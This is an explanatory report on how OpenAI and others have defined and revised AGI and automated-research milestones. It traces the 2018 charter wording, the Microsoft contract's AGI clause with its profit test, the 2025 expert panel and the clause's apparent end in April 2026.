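# How AI companies have redefined AGI and automated-research milestones

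## What a milestone consists of and how it can change

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability at roughly the human level or above, unlike a program that can only play chess or only read X-rays. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has built its mission around AGI, and Google DeepMind and other developers are also working toward it. There is no agreed test for AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, starts from the premise that the field lacks a clear framework even for measuring progress.

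The term AGI is older than the companies' promises, and two early definitions of it did not mention money or jobs. According to Burnell and colleagues, Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, for systems that rival the human brain and can take its place in almost any operation. Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, coined it again in 2001 as the title for a book by Ben Goertzel. The definition in that book stressed learning to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was built.

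AI companies have since also promised automated coders, automated research assistants, and automated scientists, often by a stated date. A milestone is a promised achievement of this kind.

### The charter definition

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter that defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is probably the most quoted definition in the industry. It sounds firmer than older definitions because it refers to something economists can measure, but each of its phrases can still be interpreted in more than one way.

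OpenAI did not specify how much human involvement a "highly autonomous" system could still need. A person may set the system's goal, split the work into steps, approve each step or check the result. The question became practical with agents, AI models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a browser. An agent that works for two days on a job someone has specified in detail carries out the work autonomously but has no say in what the job is.

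The meaning of "outperform humans" depends on which humans are meant. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes the thresholds in "Levels of AGI", a scale that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023. A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system beats everyone. Burnell and colleagues instead used a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education as their comparison group. The gap between the two groups is large. For example, the median adult knows far less about tax law than the median tax lawyer.

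The charter wording also fits both a model that outperforms people only in a laboratory and one that does so in actual work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and RAND staff checked, separates three stages: a capability exists somewhere, businesses use it, and society measurably changes. A model could outperform accountants in a laboratory years before any business used it for accounting.

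RAND's researchers also single out "most" as ambiguous. Suppose, with invented figures, that an economy has 100 kinds of work, of which 60 bring in $1 billion a year each and 40 bring in $2 billion each. A system that beats people at only the 60 lower-value kinds covers 60% of the kinds of work but 43% of the value ($60 billion out of $140 billion). It is AGI if "most" refers to the number of kinds of work, but not if it refers to their value.

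The phrase "economically valuable work" doesn't specify whether jobs like plumbing and nursing count or only desk work, or which prices should be used to measure value. If software makes translation nearly free, translation becomes a smaller share of the total, so a company measuring at current prices could automate job after job and still fall short of "most". At 2018 prices, it might have passed that threshold long before. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by leaving out economic value. It defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores models on ten mental abilities. GPT-5 scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories, though a system with that weakness could still earn a lot of money.

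OpenAI's charter is a mission statement, so it can reasonably define AGI loosely. Few people would complain about a hospital that promised "good health" without a threshold. The looseness starts to matter once somebody attaches a right or a duty to the term.

People also began paraphrasing the charter early. On 10 April 2018, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* quoted the new wording and added that OpenAI wanted to make machines smarter than people. OpenAI later used nearly the same paraphrase. *Our vision for the future of AGI* replaces the charter's words about work with "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could meet the charter's standard, which concerns output, without meeting the later one, which concerns intelligence, or the reverse.

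### Six parts of a promise

A milestone has six parts: the task, the independence required, the scope, the measure, the judge and the date. Companies seldom state all six. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, calls the unstated parts hidden parameters and argues that they largely determine whether a milestone counts as met.

A software company might promise in January "an automated accountant by June" and spell out every part of that milestone. It could then change any part without changing the name.

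| Part | The January promise | An easier version | A harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Close a firm's monthly accounts | Sort receipts into categories | Close the accounts and file the yearly tax return |
| Independence | Nobody steps in before the accounts are final | An accountant corrects every entry | Nobody steps in, and the system chases missing papers itself |
| Scope | Any firm with fewer than 200 staff | Cafés that already use the company's software | Any firm, multinationals included |
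| Measure | No more errors than a licensed accountant makes | Hours of bookkeeping the system has run | Fewer errors than the best of ten licensed accountants |
| Judge | An outside audit firm | The company's own product team | A panel that the customers choose |
| Date | 30 June | 31 December | 31 March |

Most of the easier versions are defensible on their own. It is prudent to have an accountant check the entries, and sensible to start with cafés. Together, though, they describe a tool that sorts receipts for cafés under an accountant's supervision, and whose makers count the hours it runs and grade their own work. The company could still issue a press release in June titled "automated accountant", which would badly mislead a customer who remembered the January version.

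The measure is the part of a milestone that outsiders most easily overlook, because a single number can hide a change in how it was obtained. For example, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal for themselves. The model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Both setups are legitimate, since people may reasonably want to know what a model can do with its own tools. But whether the model met a milestone of "90% on ARC-AGI-3" would depend on the setup, which the milestone would probably not have specified.

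The task matters most for automated research, meaning the use of AI agents to do the work of AI research itself. That work has many pieces. Long Yue (2026), in a Chinese-language report for Wallstreetcn, describes a classification by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI has used for its own staff's work:

- deciding what to do
- designing the study
- building code and datasets
- running training and evaluations
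- analysing the results
- communicating findings and decisions

By OpenAI's figures, agents did more of all six between January and August 2026, but deciding what to do remained a small share of their output. So "automated researcher" might mean a system that runs experiments or one that also chooses which experiments are worth running, and these are very different achievements. Companies care about the difference because advances in research speed up later research. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within a few years.

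### Kinds of revision

A clarification fills in something the old wording left open, without taking anything away. For example, the accounting company might explain in February that "monthly accounts" includes payroll. A narrowing keeps the name but reduces the task, the independence or the scope, such as by limiting the service to cafés when it previously covered all firms with under 200 staff.

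Most disputes are about whether a company has clarified a milestone or weakened it. One workable test is whether some system would fail the old wording on every reasonable reading but pass the new one. If so, the milestone has been weakened. The test doesn't work when the old wording was so loose that almost any system could pass, and the charter definition is nearly that loose. A company that adopts the easiest permitted reading of a vague milestone has technically only clarified it, but has still made it easier to meet.

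Sometimes a company replaces the term. In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale running from chatbots to AI that can do the work of an organisation. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, noticed that AGI was not on it and asked whether Level 4, Level 5 or some unannounced Level 6 would count. OpenAI could make real progress on the new scale without settling whether it had kept its old promise of AGI.

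A company can keep a milestone's wording but change who decides whether it has been met. OpenAI and Microsoft did this in October 2025, when they added an independent expert panel to verify any AGI declaration. A company can also declare that it has reached the milestone. Unless there is a fixed test and a published result, the declaration redefines the term, because the term then covers whatever system the company had at the time. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, rightly compared the remark with the charter definition.

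Definitions can also become stricter. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AGI as a "constantly moving goalpost" whose criteria shift as AI systems master tasks once thought to need human intellect, which means the criteria tend to get harder to meet. RAND's researchers list a demanding variant that requires a system to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A definition can also become easier to test. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) records a 2022 proposal by the AI critic Gary Marcus that a single system should succeed at three or more of five set tasks, one of them Steve Wozniak's coffee-making test. Sceptics may be tempted to tighten a definition whenever a model meets it. Anyone who does this can never turn out to be wrong, and should face the same questions as a company that loosens its definition.

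### What hangs on the wording, and how to test a change

The definition of AGI most plainly affects contract rights. For years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the successive wordings from OpenAI's own pages. OpenAI's charter also contains a less familiar pledge to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with good values that comes close to building AGI first. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Whether a rival meets that condition depends on how AGI is defined, since several may already have qualified under a loose definition and none may be close under a demanding one.

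Sarma and colleagues point out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind call for extra precautions when a model develops particular dangerous capabilities, regardless of anyone's view of AGI. Anthropic's policy names autonomous AI research as one such capability.

Public credibility is harder to quantify, but it affects investors, recruits and legislators. It also creates an incentive that conflicts with the safety duties. A company gains from saying early that it has reached a milestone when it is courting investors, but from saying that it has not yet reached it when a safety threshold would slow it down. One should therefore not expect companies to always revise milestones in the same direction.

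The cases differ in three ways: how the wording changed and when, what depended on the wording at the time, and whether the company made the change before or after it knew the result. The last matters most, because a company that already knows the result can choose wording to fit it. Medical researchers register a trial's outcomes before they collect the data for the same reason. Timing is an imperfect guide, since a company's staff may know how a model performs months before the public does, and a revision that seems to precede the result may have been made after staff knew it.

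Even suspicious timing doesn't establish why a definition changed. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a newsletter essay by The Enlightened Spectator, offers two readings of OpenAI's definitions: the company was refining a rough first guess as it learned what it was building, or it kept the term vague wherever precision would have made it accountable. Aguilera Briones, writing about the Microsoft contract, concludes that outsiders can see from the public documents what changed but can only infer why. In *Our principles*, from April 2026, OpenAI promised to be open about when, how and why its operating principles change, which at least gives outsiders a standard to apply. Definitions of milestones are not quite operating principles, but it would be odd for the company to be less open about them.

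### Timeline, 2018 to December 2026

- April 2018: OpenAI publishes the charter definition of AGI.
- July 2019: Microsoft invests in OpenAI, which intends to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".
- February 2023: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".
- 2023: An undisclosed agreement with Microsoft ties AGI to about $100 billion in profits, as The Information reports in December 2024.
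- July 2024: OpenAI shows staff its five-level scale, without AGI on it.
- October 2025: OpenAI and Microsoft add the expert panel; Altman calls an "intern-level" AI research assistant plausible by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028.
- April 2026: OpenAI issues new principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as "less AGI"; a new Microsoft deal makes OpenAI's payments independent of its technology progress.
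- 3 September 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman welcomes reporters to "the AGI era".
- 6 September 2026: OpenAI says it has built its automated research intern, as reported by Chen (2026), in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.
- December 2026: Fifteen months remain until OpenAI's date for an automated AI researcher.

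## The Microsoft contract from 2019 to mid-2025: a capability test, then a profit test

The charter definition gained a commercial use in July 2019, when Microsoft announced in *OpenAI forms exclusive computing partnership with Microsoft* (2019) that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and that the two companies would build a computing platform for developing AGI. OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so someone would eventually have to decide where pre-AGI technology ended. The contract terms covering this became known as the AGI clause.

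OpenAI's founders had worried about who would control AGI well before Microsoft invested. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* lists the exhibits from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In a September 2017 email, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded the company with Musk, objected to a structure that could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In an August 2018 term sheet for its planned profit-making arm, OpenAI told investors to think of their money as something like a donation and warned that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". A clause that kept AGI from an investor is consistent with both documents.

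### How the 2019 clause worked

The 2019 agreement became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's trial. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (Field, 2026, *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, The Verge).

This is the charter definition with the plural "systems" made singular. A collection of programs, such as one for translation and another for bookkeeping, could meet the charter's definition if together they beat people at most work. Read literally, the contract requires a single system that does all of that work, which is slightly harder to achieve, though the lawyers may not have intended any difference.

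OpenAI described the procedure on its own website, and VentureBeat quoted the description in 2023. It had four steps:

1. OpenAI develops a system that might meet the definition.
2. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which then had six members, decides whether the company has "attained AGI".
3. If the board decides that it has, the system is "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft".
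4. Microsoft keeps its licences to the earlier, pre-AGI technology.

If OpenAI's board had declared a new, better model to be AGI, Microsoft could have kept selling products built on the older model but would have had no right to the new one. The older model would have lost value as customers moved to whoever could offer something better.

Other accounts describe a bigger loss, or none at all. In Willison's history of the clause, Microsoft's commercial rights become null and void, which seems to include its rights to older models. Axios' *OpenAI's and Microsoft's AI wishlists* (2025) describes the rights as "significantly curtailed". The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* cites a source who told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, AGI or not. That is difficult to reconcile with Microsoft's efforts to get rid of the clause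 in 2025, which it would have had little reason to make if it already had everything until 2030. OpenAI's own description is probably the best guide, though it only summarizes the contract.

In that description, Microsoft had no vote on the board's decision. Microsoft could presumably have argued in court that the system didn't meet the definition, but a judge would have had very little guidance on what "most economically valuable work" means. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a 2026 Reuters commentary, warns that such an opaque trigger invites disputes.

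The Information reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* (2025) that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about giving up rights to AGI in 2019, because people in the industry regarded it as a fantasy. By 2023 Microsoft was building its products on OpenAI's models and had much more to lose. It committed a further $10 billion that year, much of it in cloud computing instead of cash, according to Fortune (2024).

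### The 2023 addition: "sufficient AGI"

In 2023 the two companies added a second test, "sufficient AGI", which measured profit. The test depended on how OpenAI had agreed to pay its early investors. Its profit-making arm capped their returns, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Fortune gives the cap for the first backers as 100 times their investment.

The Information, as quoted by Willison, reported the new test in December 2024. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could earn enough to pay its earliest investors, including Microsoft, the maximum profits their caps allowed. Those profits totaled about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI had given to investors.

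Several commentators shortened this to "AGI means $100 billion in profit", which leaves out some details. The figure is a total, with no annual deadline. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* guessed that it was annual, which would have made the test far harder. The systems also only had to be able to generate the profit, so OpenAI didn't have to have earned it yet. The phrase "only when" suggests that this condition applied in addition to others. The Decoder describes the test this way, saying that a system had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also generate the maximum returns.

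In 2025, Wired described the clause as having three parts. The first was the board's power to declare AGI under the charter definition. The second was the profit test, and Microsoft had to approve any claim by OpenAI to have passed it. The third limited Microsoft's own pursuit of AGI. The third part made the first riskier for Microsoft, because if Microsoft lost access to OpenAI's best system, it would also have been restricted in building a replacement.

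These accounts are hard to reconcile. If OpenAI had to pass the profit test before any declaration took effect, then Microsoft's right of approval amounted to a veto, and it had little to fear from OpenAI's board. Yet in 2025 Microsoft acted as though it had much to fear. A declaration by the board would probably still have hurt Microsoft without the profit test, and passing the test would have hurt it more. This is an inference from how the parties behaved, and the full text of the 2023 agreement could contradict it.

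The addition changed the milestone's measure from work to money and made Microsoft one of the judges. Neither judge was neutral, since OpenAI would get its technology back by announcing AGI and Microsoft stood to lose by agreeing. Because the new test was stricter than the old one, OpenAI can't be accused of making AGI easier to reach, but it can be criticized for secrecy. In 2023 it was still telling the public that its board would decide, and the public learned about the profit test only when somebody showed the investor documents to reporters.

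### The $92 billion target

Musk's trial produced a second number relevant to the profit test. In a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, the company's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on a cumulative $13 billion investment in OpenAI, or about seven times the money, as GeekWire reported from the courtroom. The $13 billion consisted of $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended the investments on the stand, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) quotes him saying they "worked out well because we took the risk".

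The memo called the $92 billion a "target redemption amount", in California Insider's account of Nadella's cross-examination. A footnote added an increase of 20% a year, starting in 2025. At that rate an amount doubles in about 3.8 years (the natural logarithm of 2 divided by that of 1.2). If the first increase applied in 2025, and Microsoft received no payments in the meantime, the target would grow like this:

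| Year | Target after that year's increase |
|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | $92 billion |
| 2025 | $110 billion |
| 2026 | $132 billion |
| 2027 | $159 billion |
| 2028 | $191 billion |
| 2029 | $229 billion |
| 2030 | $275 billion |

California Insider also mentions an adjustment for inflation. If this came on top of the 20%, the amount would double sooner. With 3% inflation, for example, it would grow 23% a year and double in about 3.3 years.

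The threshold for AGI may have been rising at the same speed, but this is an inference that still needs to be checked against the documents. The profit test referred to the maximum that early investors could receive, Microsoft was by far the largest of them, and the maximum was growing. The two figures are also close, since $92 billion for Microsoft would leave about $8 billion of the reported $100 billion for everyone else. However, the memo concerned Microsoft's expected return, and the 2023 agreement might have fixed the AGI threshold at a set amount or calculated it in some other way.

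The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If the inference is right, the target would have reached about $229 billion by then, two and a half times its starting level, and would have risen by another $46 billion the next year. The same system could have qualified as AGI in 2024 and failed to qualify in 2029. Someone who read only the charter would not have known that the target was rising. The restructuring of October 2025 changed the caps, so the question no longer affected Microsoft's returns.

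### Profit as a measure of capability

The usual objection to the profit test is that making money is different from being intelligent. Thurrott's article calls the test "patently ludicrous" on the grounds that AGI is a technical term and people can tell whether a system is AGI by using it.

Two hypothetical products show how much profit and capability can differ. The first only places advertisements, but it does this better than any rival and earns $10 billion a year in profit for ten years, reaching the full $100 billion. The second can do every kind of desk work as well as a skilled person, but it earns nothing because its owner gives it away, as a nonprofit with OpenAI's mission might well decide to do.

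The Decoder reports that a system had to pass both tests. If so, the advertising product would fail on capability, and the profit test would not cause it to be wrongly counted as AGI. The free product is harder to judge. The reported wording requires only the ability to generate the profits, so its owner could argue that it passes because people would pay for it if they had to. Microsoft could answer that a product with no revenue hasn't demonstrated that ability. A general system with strong competitors might fail even on the owner's reading. If three companies each had an equally good system, they would probably cut prices until nobody made much profit, and all three might miss the AGI threshold that any of them could have reached alone.

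The profit test also fits awkwardly with the 2018 term sheet, in which OpenAI warned investors that money might not mean much after AGI. If a system abolished scarcity, it might have been hard to show that it could generate $100 billion in profit. Willison quotes a joking hypothetical that the columnist Matt Levine wrote in 2023, in which OpenAI's superintelligence solves all of humanity's problems and ends capitalism, and the investors get a cheque for their capped return and nothing else.

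Still, the test has a reasonable defence. A contract needs a condition that two companies, and if necessary a judge, can measure. The charter's wording offers nothing to measure, but companies have long experience of auditing profits. The test also makes much more sense as a repayment condition than as a theory of intelligence. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in a company whose nonprofit board could cut it off from the best products and had no duty to protect Microsoft's interests. An investor in that position would naturally ask for a guarantee that the technology could first generate the promised returns. On this view, the name causes most of the trouble, and hardly anyone would have found the condition ludicrous if the lawyers had called it "sufficient earning power".

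The defence is weaker than it looks, though, because the parties had to judge whether a system was able to earn the money, which requires a forecast. A system earning $5 billion a year would take 20 years to reach $100 billion, while one earning $25 billion a year would take four. The reported wording doesn't specify how many years are allowed or whose sales projections to use. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore look at the same accounts and disagree about whether OpenAI had AGI, which is the kind of argument the number was supposed to prevent. Microsoft's right of approval would have settled the argument in practice, but only by letting one party decide.

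OpenAI still seems willing to tie money to AGI. A Daily Star commentary cites a report by The Information that a large contribution from Amazon to OpenAI's $110 billion fundraising in 2026 could depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI.

### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, had tried to use the definition against both companies. In a 2024 complaint published by HackerNoon, he alleged that OpenAI had already "reached the threshold of AGI" and then restricted access to the technology for private gain. His example was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. He cited Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

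If he was correct, Microsoft had no right to the model behind many of its new products, because OpenAI had said that Microsoft's licences covered only pre-AGI technology. But the contract's wording gave the claim little support. The researchers called GPT-4 incomplete, and a chatbot that needed a person to prompt it at every turn was not "highly autonomous" on any natural reading. The decision also belonged to OpenAI's board, which had not declared that AGI had been reached. Still, the definition was loose enough that a litigant could quote Microsoft's own scientists in support of a reading that would have cost Microsoft a great deal of money.

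The 2026 trial did little to settle what AGI means. In a May 2023 text message included in the exhibits, Musk wrote that he feared Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI", which is roughly what OpenAI had said the clause would prevent. But as the lawyers prepared their closing arguments, Drew noted in *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom* that the trial had left AGI largely unaddressed. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that on 18 May the jury found Musk had sued too late. The verdict therefore gave no guidance on whether GPT-4 or any later model met the contract's definition.

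By March 2026, Musk was treating AGI as still to come, two years after he had alleged that OpenAI already had it. He posted that month that Tesla would be "one of the companies to make AGI". Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that when lawyers asked Musk about Tesla, he testified that it wasn't currently working on AGI.

### The bargaining of 2025

By the summer of 2025 both companies wanted to change the contract. OpenAI was trying to turn its profit-making arm into a more conventional company, which required Microsoft's consent. Axios reported that SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could reduce the billions it had promised if OpenAI didn't finish restructuring by the end of the year.

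Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030, and the main risk to that access was a declaration of AGI. Microsoft asked OpenAI to remove the AGI clause, and OpenAI refused, according to Arab News' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025), a Reuters story from 26 June. The Decoder described Microsoft as withholding its approval of the restructuring as leverage. OpenAI was reportedly considering an antitrust suit, according to Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*. In public, the two companies issued a joint statement about their "long-term, productive partnership".

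The clause gave OpenAI leverage in these talks even if the board never invoked it. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the same point. Suppose OpenAI had built a coding agent that was better than expert programmers, and the board had declared it to be AGI. This would have been a stretch, since programming is only a small part of economically valuable work, but the board might have argued that an agent able to write any software could soon automate most other desk jobs too. Even though the declaration would probably have failed in court, Microsoft would have had to choose between accepting it and spending years litigating the meaning of "most", possibly without access to OpenAI's newest models.

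In 2025 Nadella dismissed claims of AGI as benchmark hacking and said the real test would be the world economy growing at 10% a year. It normally grows at around 3%, so under his test Microsoft could have expected to keep its licence for a very long time. His view was about as convenient for Microsoft as an early declaration of AGI would have been for OpenAI. He may well have been sincere, and growth is in some ways a better measure than a board's opinion, because it requires people to use the technology. But two years earlier, in a research paper that did not affect the licence, Microsoft's researchers had been willing to view GPT-4 as an early AGI.

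The clause was one item in a larger negotiation. Axios reported that the companies were also discussing how to convert Microsoft's 49% stake in the capped-profit business into ordinary ownership, how to divide future revenue, and whether OpenAI could sell its services through other cloud providers such as Amazon. One of its sources thought both companies were mostly acting in good faith. Each could plausibly give way on AGI in return for something it wanted more, and a definition reached that way will reflect what the two companies needed that year at least as much as anyone's considered view of intelligence.

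At the end of July the talks were still going on, and Bloomberg reported that a revised deal could come within weeks. OpenAI announced the deal in October. Microsoft's exclusive rights would still last until AGI, and an expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI.

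## The expert panel of 2025 and the end of the AGI clause in 2026

OpenAI and Microsoft signed their new agreement on 28 October 2025. Microsoft consented to OpenAI's restructuring and received about 27% of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI gave up the power to decide alone when it had reached AGI. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) lists the changes and is still the best public guide to the terms.

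### What still depended on AGI

Under the agreement, several of Microsoft's rights would end once OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI and an independent panel of experts verified the declaration. As TechRadar pointed out, OpenAI could no longer make the announcement unilaterally. But it still controlled the timing, because nothing in the published terms allowed Microsoft or the panel to demand an examination of a system that OpenAI had not declared to be AGI.

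The table compares Microsoft's main rights before and after the agreement. Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, and the API lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models.

| Microsoft's right | Before | From 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models and products | Excluded any system that OpenAI's board declared to be AGI | Through 2032, including models built after AGI |
| Exclusive licence, and exclusive hosting of the API on Azure | Until AGI | Until AGI |
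| Use of research methods | No separate term made public | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | AGI systems fell outside the commercial terms | Until the panel verifies AGI |
| Developing AGI itself | Restricted | Allowed, with limits on computing power if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology before AGI |

The biggest change is in the first row. The original clause prevented an investor from getting AGI. From October 2025 it no longer did, because Microsoft would get OpenAI's models until 2032 even if they were AGI. OpenAI said this would come "with appropriate safety guardrails" but did not describe them. The terms that still depended on AGI were mostly commercial: whether Microsoft's licence was exclusive, and how long OpenAI had to pay Microsoft.

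The research methods are a partial exception. OpenAI counted models meant only for internal use as research, but it also said that research did not include model weights, the learned numbers that make up most of a model. Read literally, these two statements conflict. OpenAI probably meant that Microsoft would keep the weights of models on sale and lose access to models used only internally. A company that built a system able to do AI research on its own might well prefer to keep it for internal use. If OpenAI had done so, a ruling by the panel would have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's most valuable system.

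OpenAI's summary is also inconsistent about when the terms would end. The revenue share lasted until the panel verified AGI, the limits on Microsoft's computing power applied until somebody declared AGI, and the exclusive licence lasted simply "until" AGI. If OpenAI had declared AGI in January and the panel had confirmed it in October, Microsoft would have received its share of revenue for those nine months and been free of the computing limits. It's unclear whether its licence would still have been exclusive, though the contract may well settle this.

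### A panel without published rules

The companies disclosed almost nothing about the panel. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that they had not said who would sit on it, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. They also didn't say how the members would be chosen, when a ruling would be due or whether it could be appealed.

Some of these omissions are harmless. Companies that agree to arbitration often choose the arbitrators only after a dispute arises, and unnamed experts are harder to lobby. The panel could also have worked without an appeal, since both companies might have preferred a final answer to years of litigation.

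The panel would have needed a rule for choosing its members. If each company had picked one expert and those two had picked a third, neither company would have controlled the result. A panel picked entirely by OpenAI would have been little more independent than OpenAI's own board. The members would also have needed access to the system, possibly before its release, and enough time to test it on real work.

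A deadline mattered because OpenAI would have owed Microsoft more the longer the panel took. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue was 20%, according to Nusca (2026), in *Gird your loins, Musk v. Altman got its jury*, a Fortune newsletter. If OpenAI had revenue of $60 billion a year (an invented figure), each month of deliberation would have added $1 billion to what it owed. The process would also have needed a rule for failed declarations, because otherwise OpenAI could have lost in March and tried again in April with a slightly better model.

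The most serious gap was in the criteria, because neither company has made clear which test the panel would have applied. A panel is more neutral than OpenAI's board, but if the contract still used the 2019 definition, the panel's members would have had no more guidance than a judge. If the 2023 profit test also still applied, the panel would have needed accounting expertise at least as much as expertise in AI research.

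There is no public sign that the companies ever appointed a panel. Neither announced a member, and OpenAI made no public declaration of AGI for a panel to verify between October 2025 and April 2026. The companies may reasonably have intended to convene a panel only when they needed one, but as a result the arrangement was never tested.

Altman did not seem eager to test it either. On a livestream the day OpenAI announced the agreement, he said that aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 was more useful than trying to "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI". *OpenAI has an AGI problem* noted that OpenAI would still need to satisfy Microsoft with its definition.

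### From "unchanged" to silence in two months

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion in new funding, including up to $50 billion from Amazon. Amazon's cloud business competes with Microsoft's Azure, so the news raised a question about Microsoft's exclusive rights. The same day, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft that included the sentence "AGI definition and processes are unchanged."

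The statement also said that Azure would remain the only host for "stateless" uses of OpenAI's models, in which a program sends a prompt and gets an answer, and the connection then ends. Amazon and OpenAI were building a "stateful" service, which lets an agent remember earlier work and continue it. Any stateless requests from the Amazon partnership would still run on Azure. Microsoft kept its exclusive licence and its share of OpenAI's revenue, including revenue from deals with other cloud companies.

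The sentence on AGI confirms that the contract defined the term, but little else. "Unchanged" meant unchanged since October, and the companies had not published the definition then.

Exactly two months later, the companies changed the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced the new terms in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*:

- Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
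- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they will normally appear on Azure first.
- Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.
- OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

OpenAI's announcement did not mention AGI or the expert panel, so the end of the clause is an inference, which several writers drew the same day. Willison presented it as his own reading ("as far as I can tell"). Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, argued that "technology progress" must include AGI "under any reasonable logic". Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, read the phrase the same way, while *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* called it only "an apparent reference" to the clause. By the next morning,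 Nusca was reporting the clause's removal as fact.

The inference is very strong for the payments, since a payment that AGI could stop would not be independent of technology progress. It is just as strong for exclusivity, because there is no longer an exclusive licence for AGI to end. Microsoft's right to models and products had already stopped depending on AGI in October.

Under the October terms, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI. OpenAI didn't say in April whether this had changed. If that term remained in force, the panel must in some sense have remained too. Field concluded that the panel no longer existed. The April announcement alone doesn't establish this, but she is probably right, and Brockman's remark in September 2026 that AGI no longer triggers anything contractual supports her.

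### Why the companies dropped it

The companies said they made the amendment for simplicity, flexibility and certainty. Outsiders have suggested more specific motives, some with much stronger evidence than others.

The best-supported motive is OpenAI's need for other cloud partners. In February it had agreed to use two gigawatts' worth of Amazon's Trainium chips and to expand an existing $38 billion cloud contract by $100 billion over eight years, according to GeekWire. Zhang Yaqi (2026), citing the Financial Times in a Chinese-language article for Wallstreetcn, reported that Microsoft considered legal action because the Amazon partnership might breach its own contract with OpenAI. Microsoft could have endangered OpenAI's funding by enforcing its exclusivity. Amazon had invested $15 billion at the start and promised another $35 billion, but that promise would lapse if its collaboration agreement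 with OpenAI ended.

Amazon completed its $50 billion investment in OpenAI soon after the April amendment. It disclosed the completion on 31 July, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Zhang writes that people familiar with the deal told the Financial Times that Amazon agreed to pay the full amount only after OpenAI and Microsoft had renegotiated.

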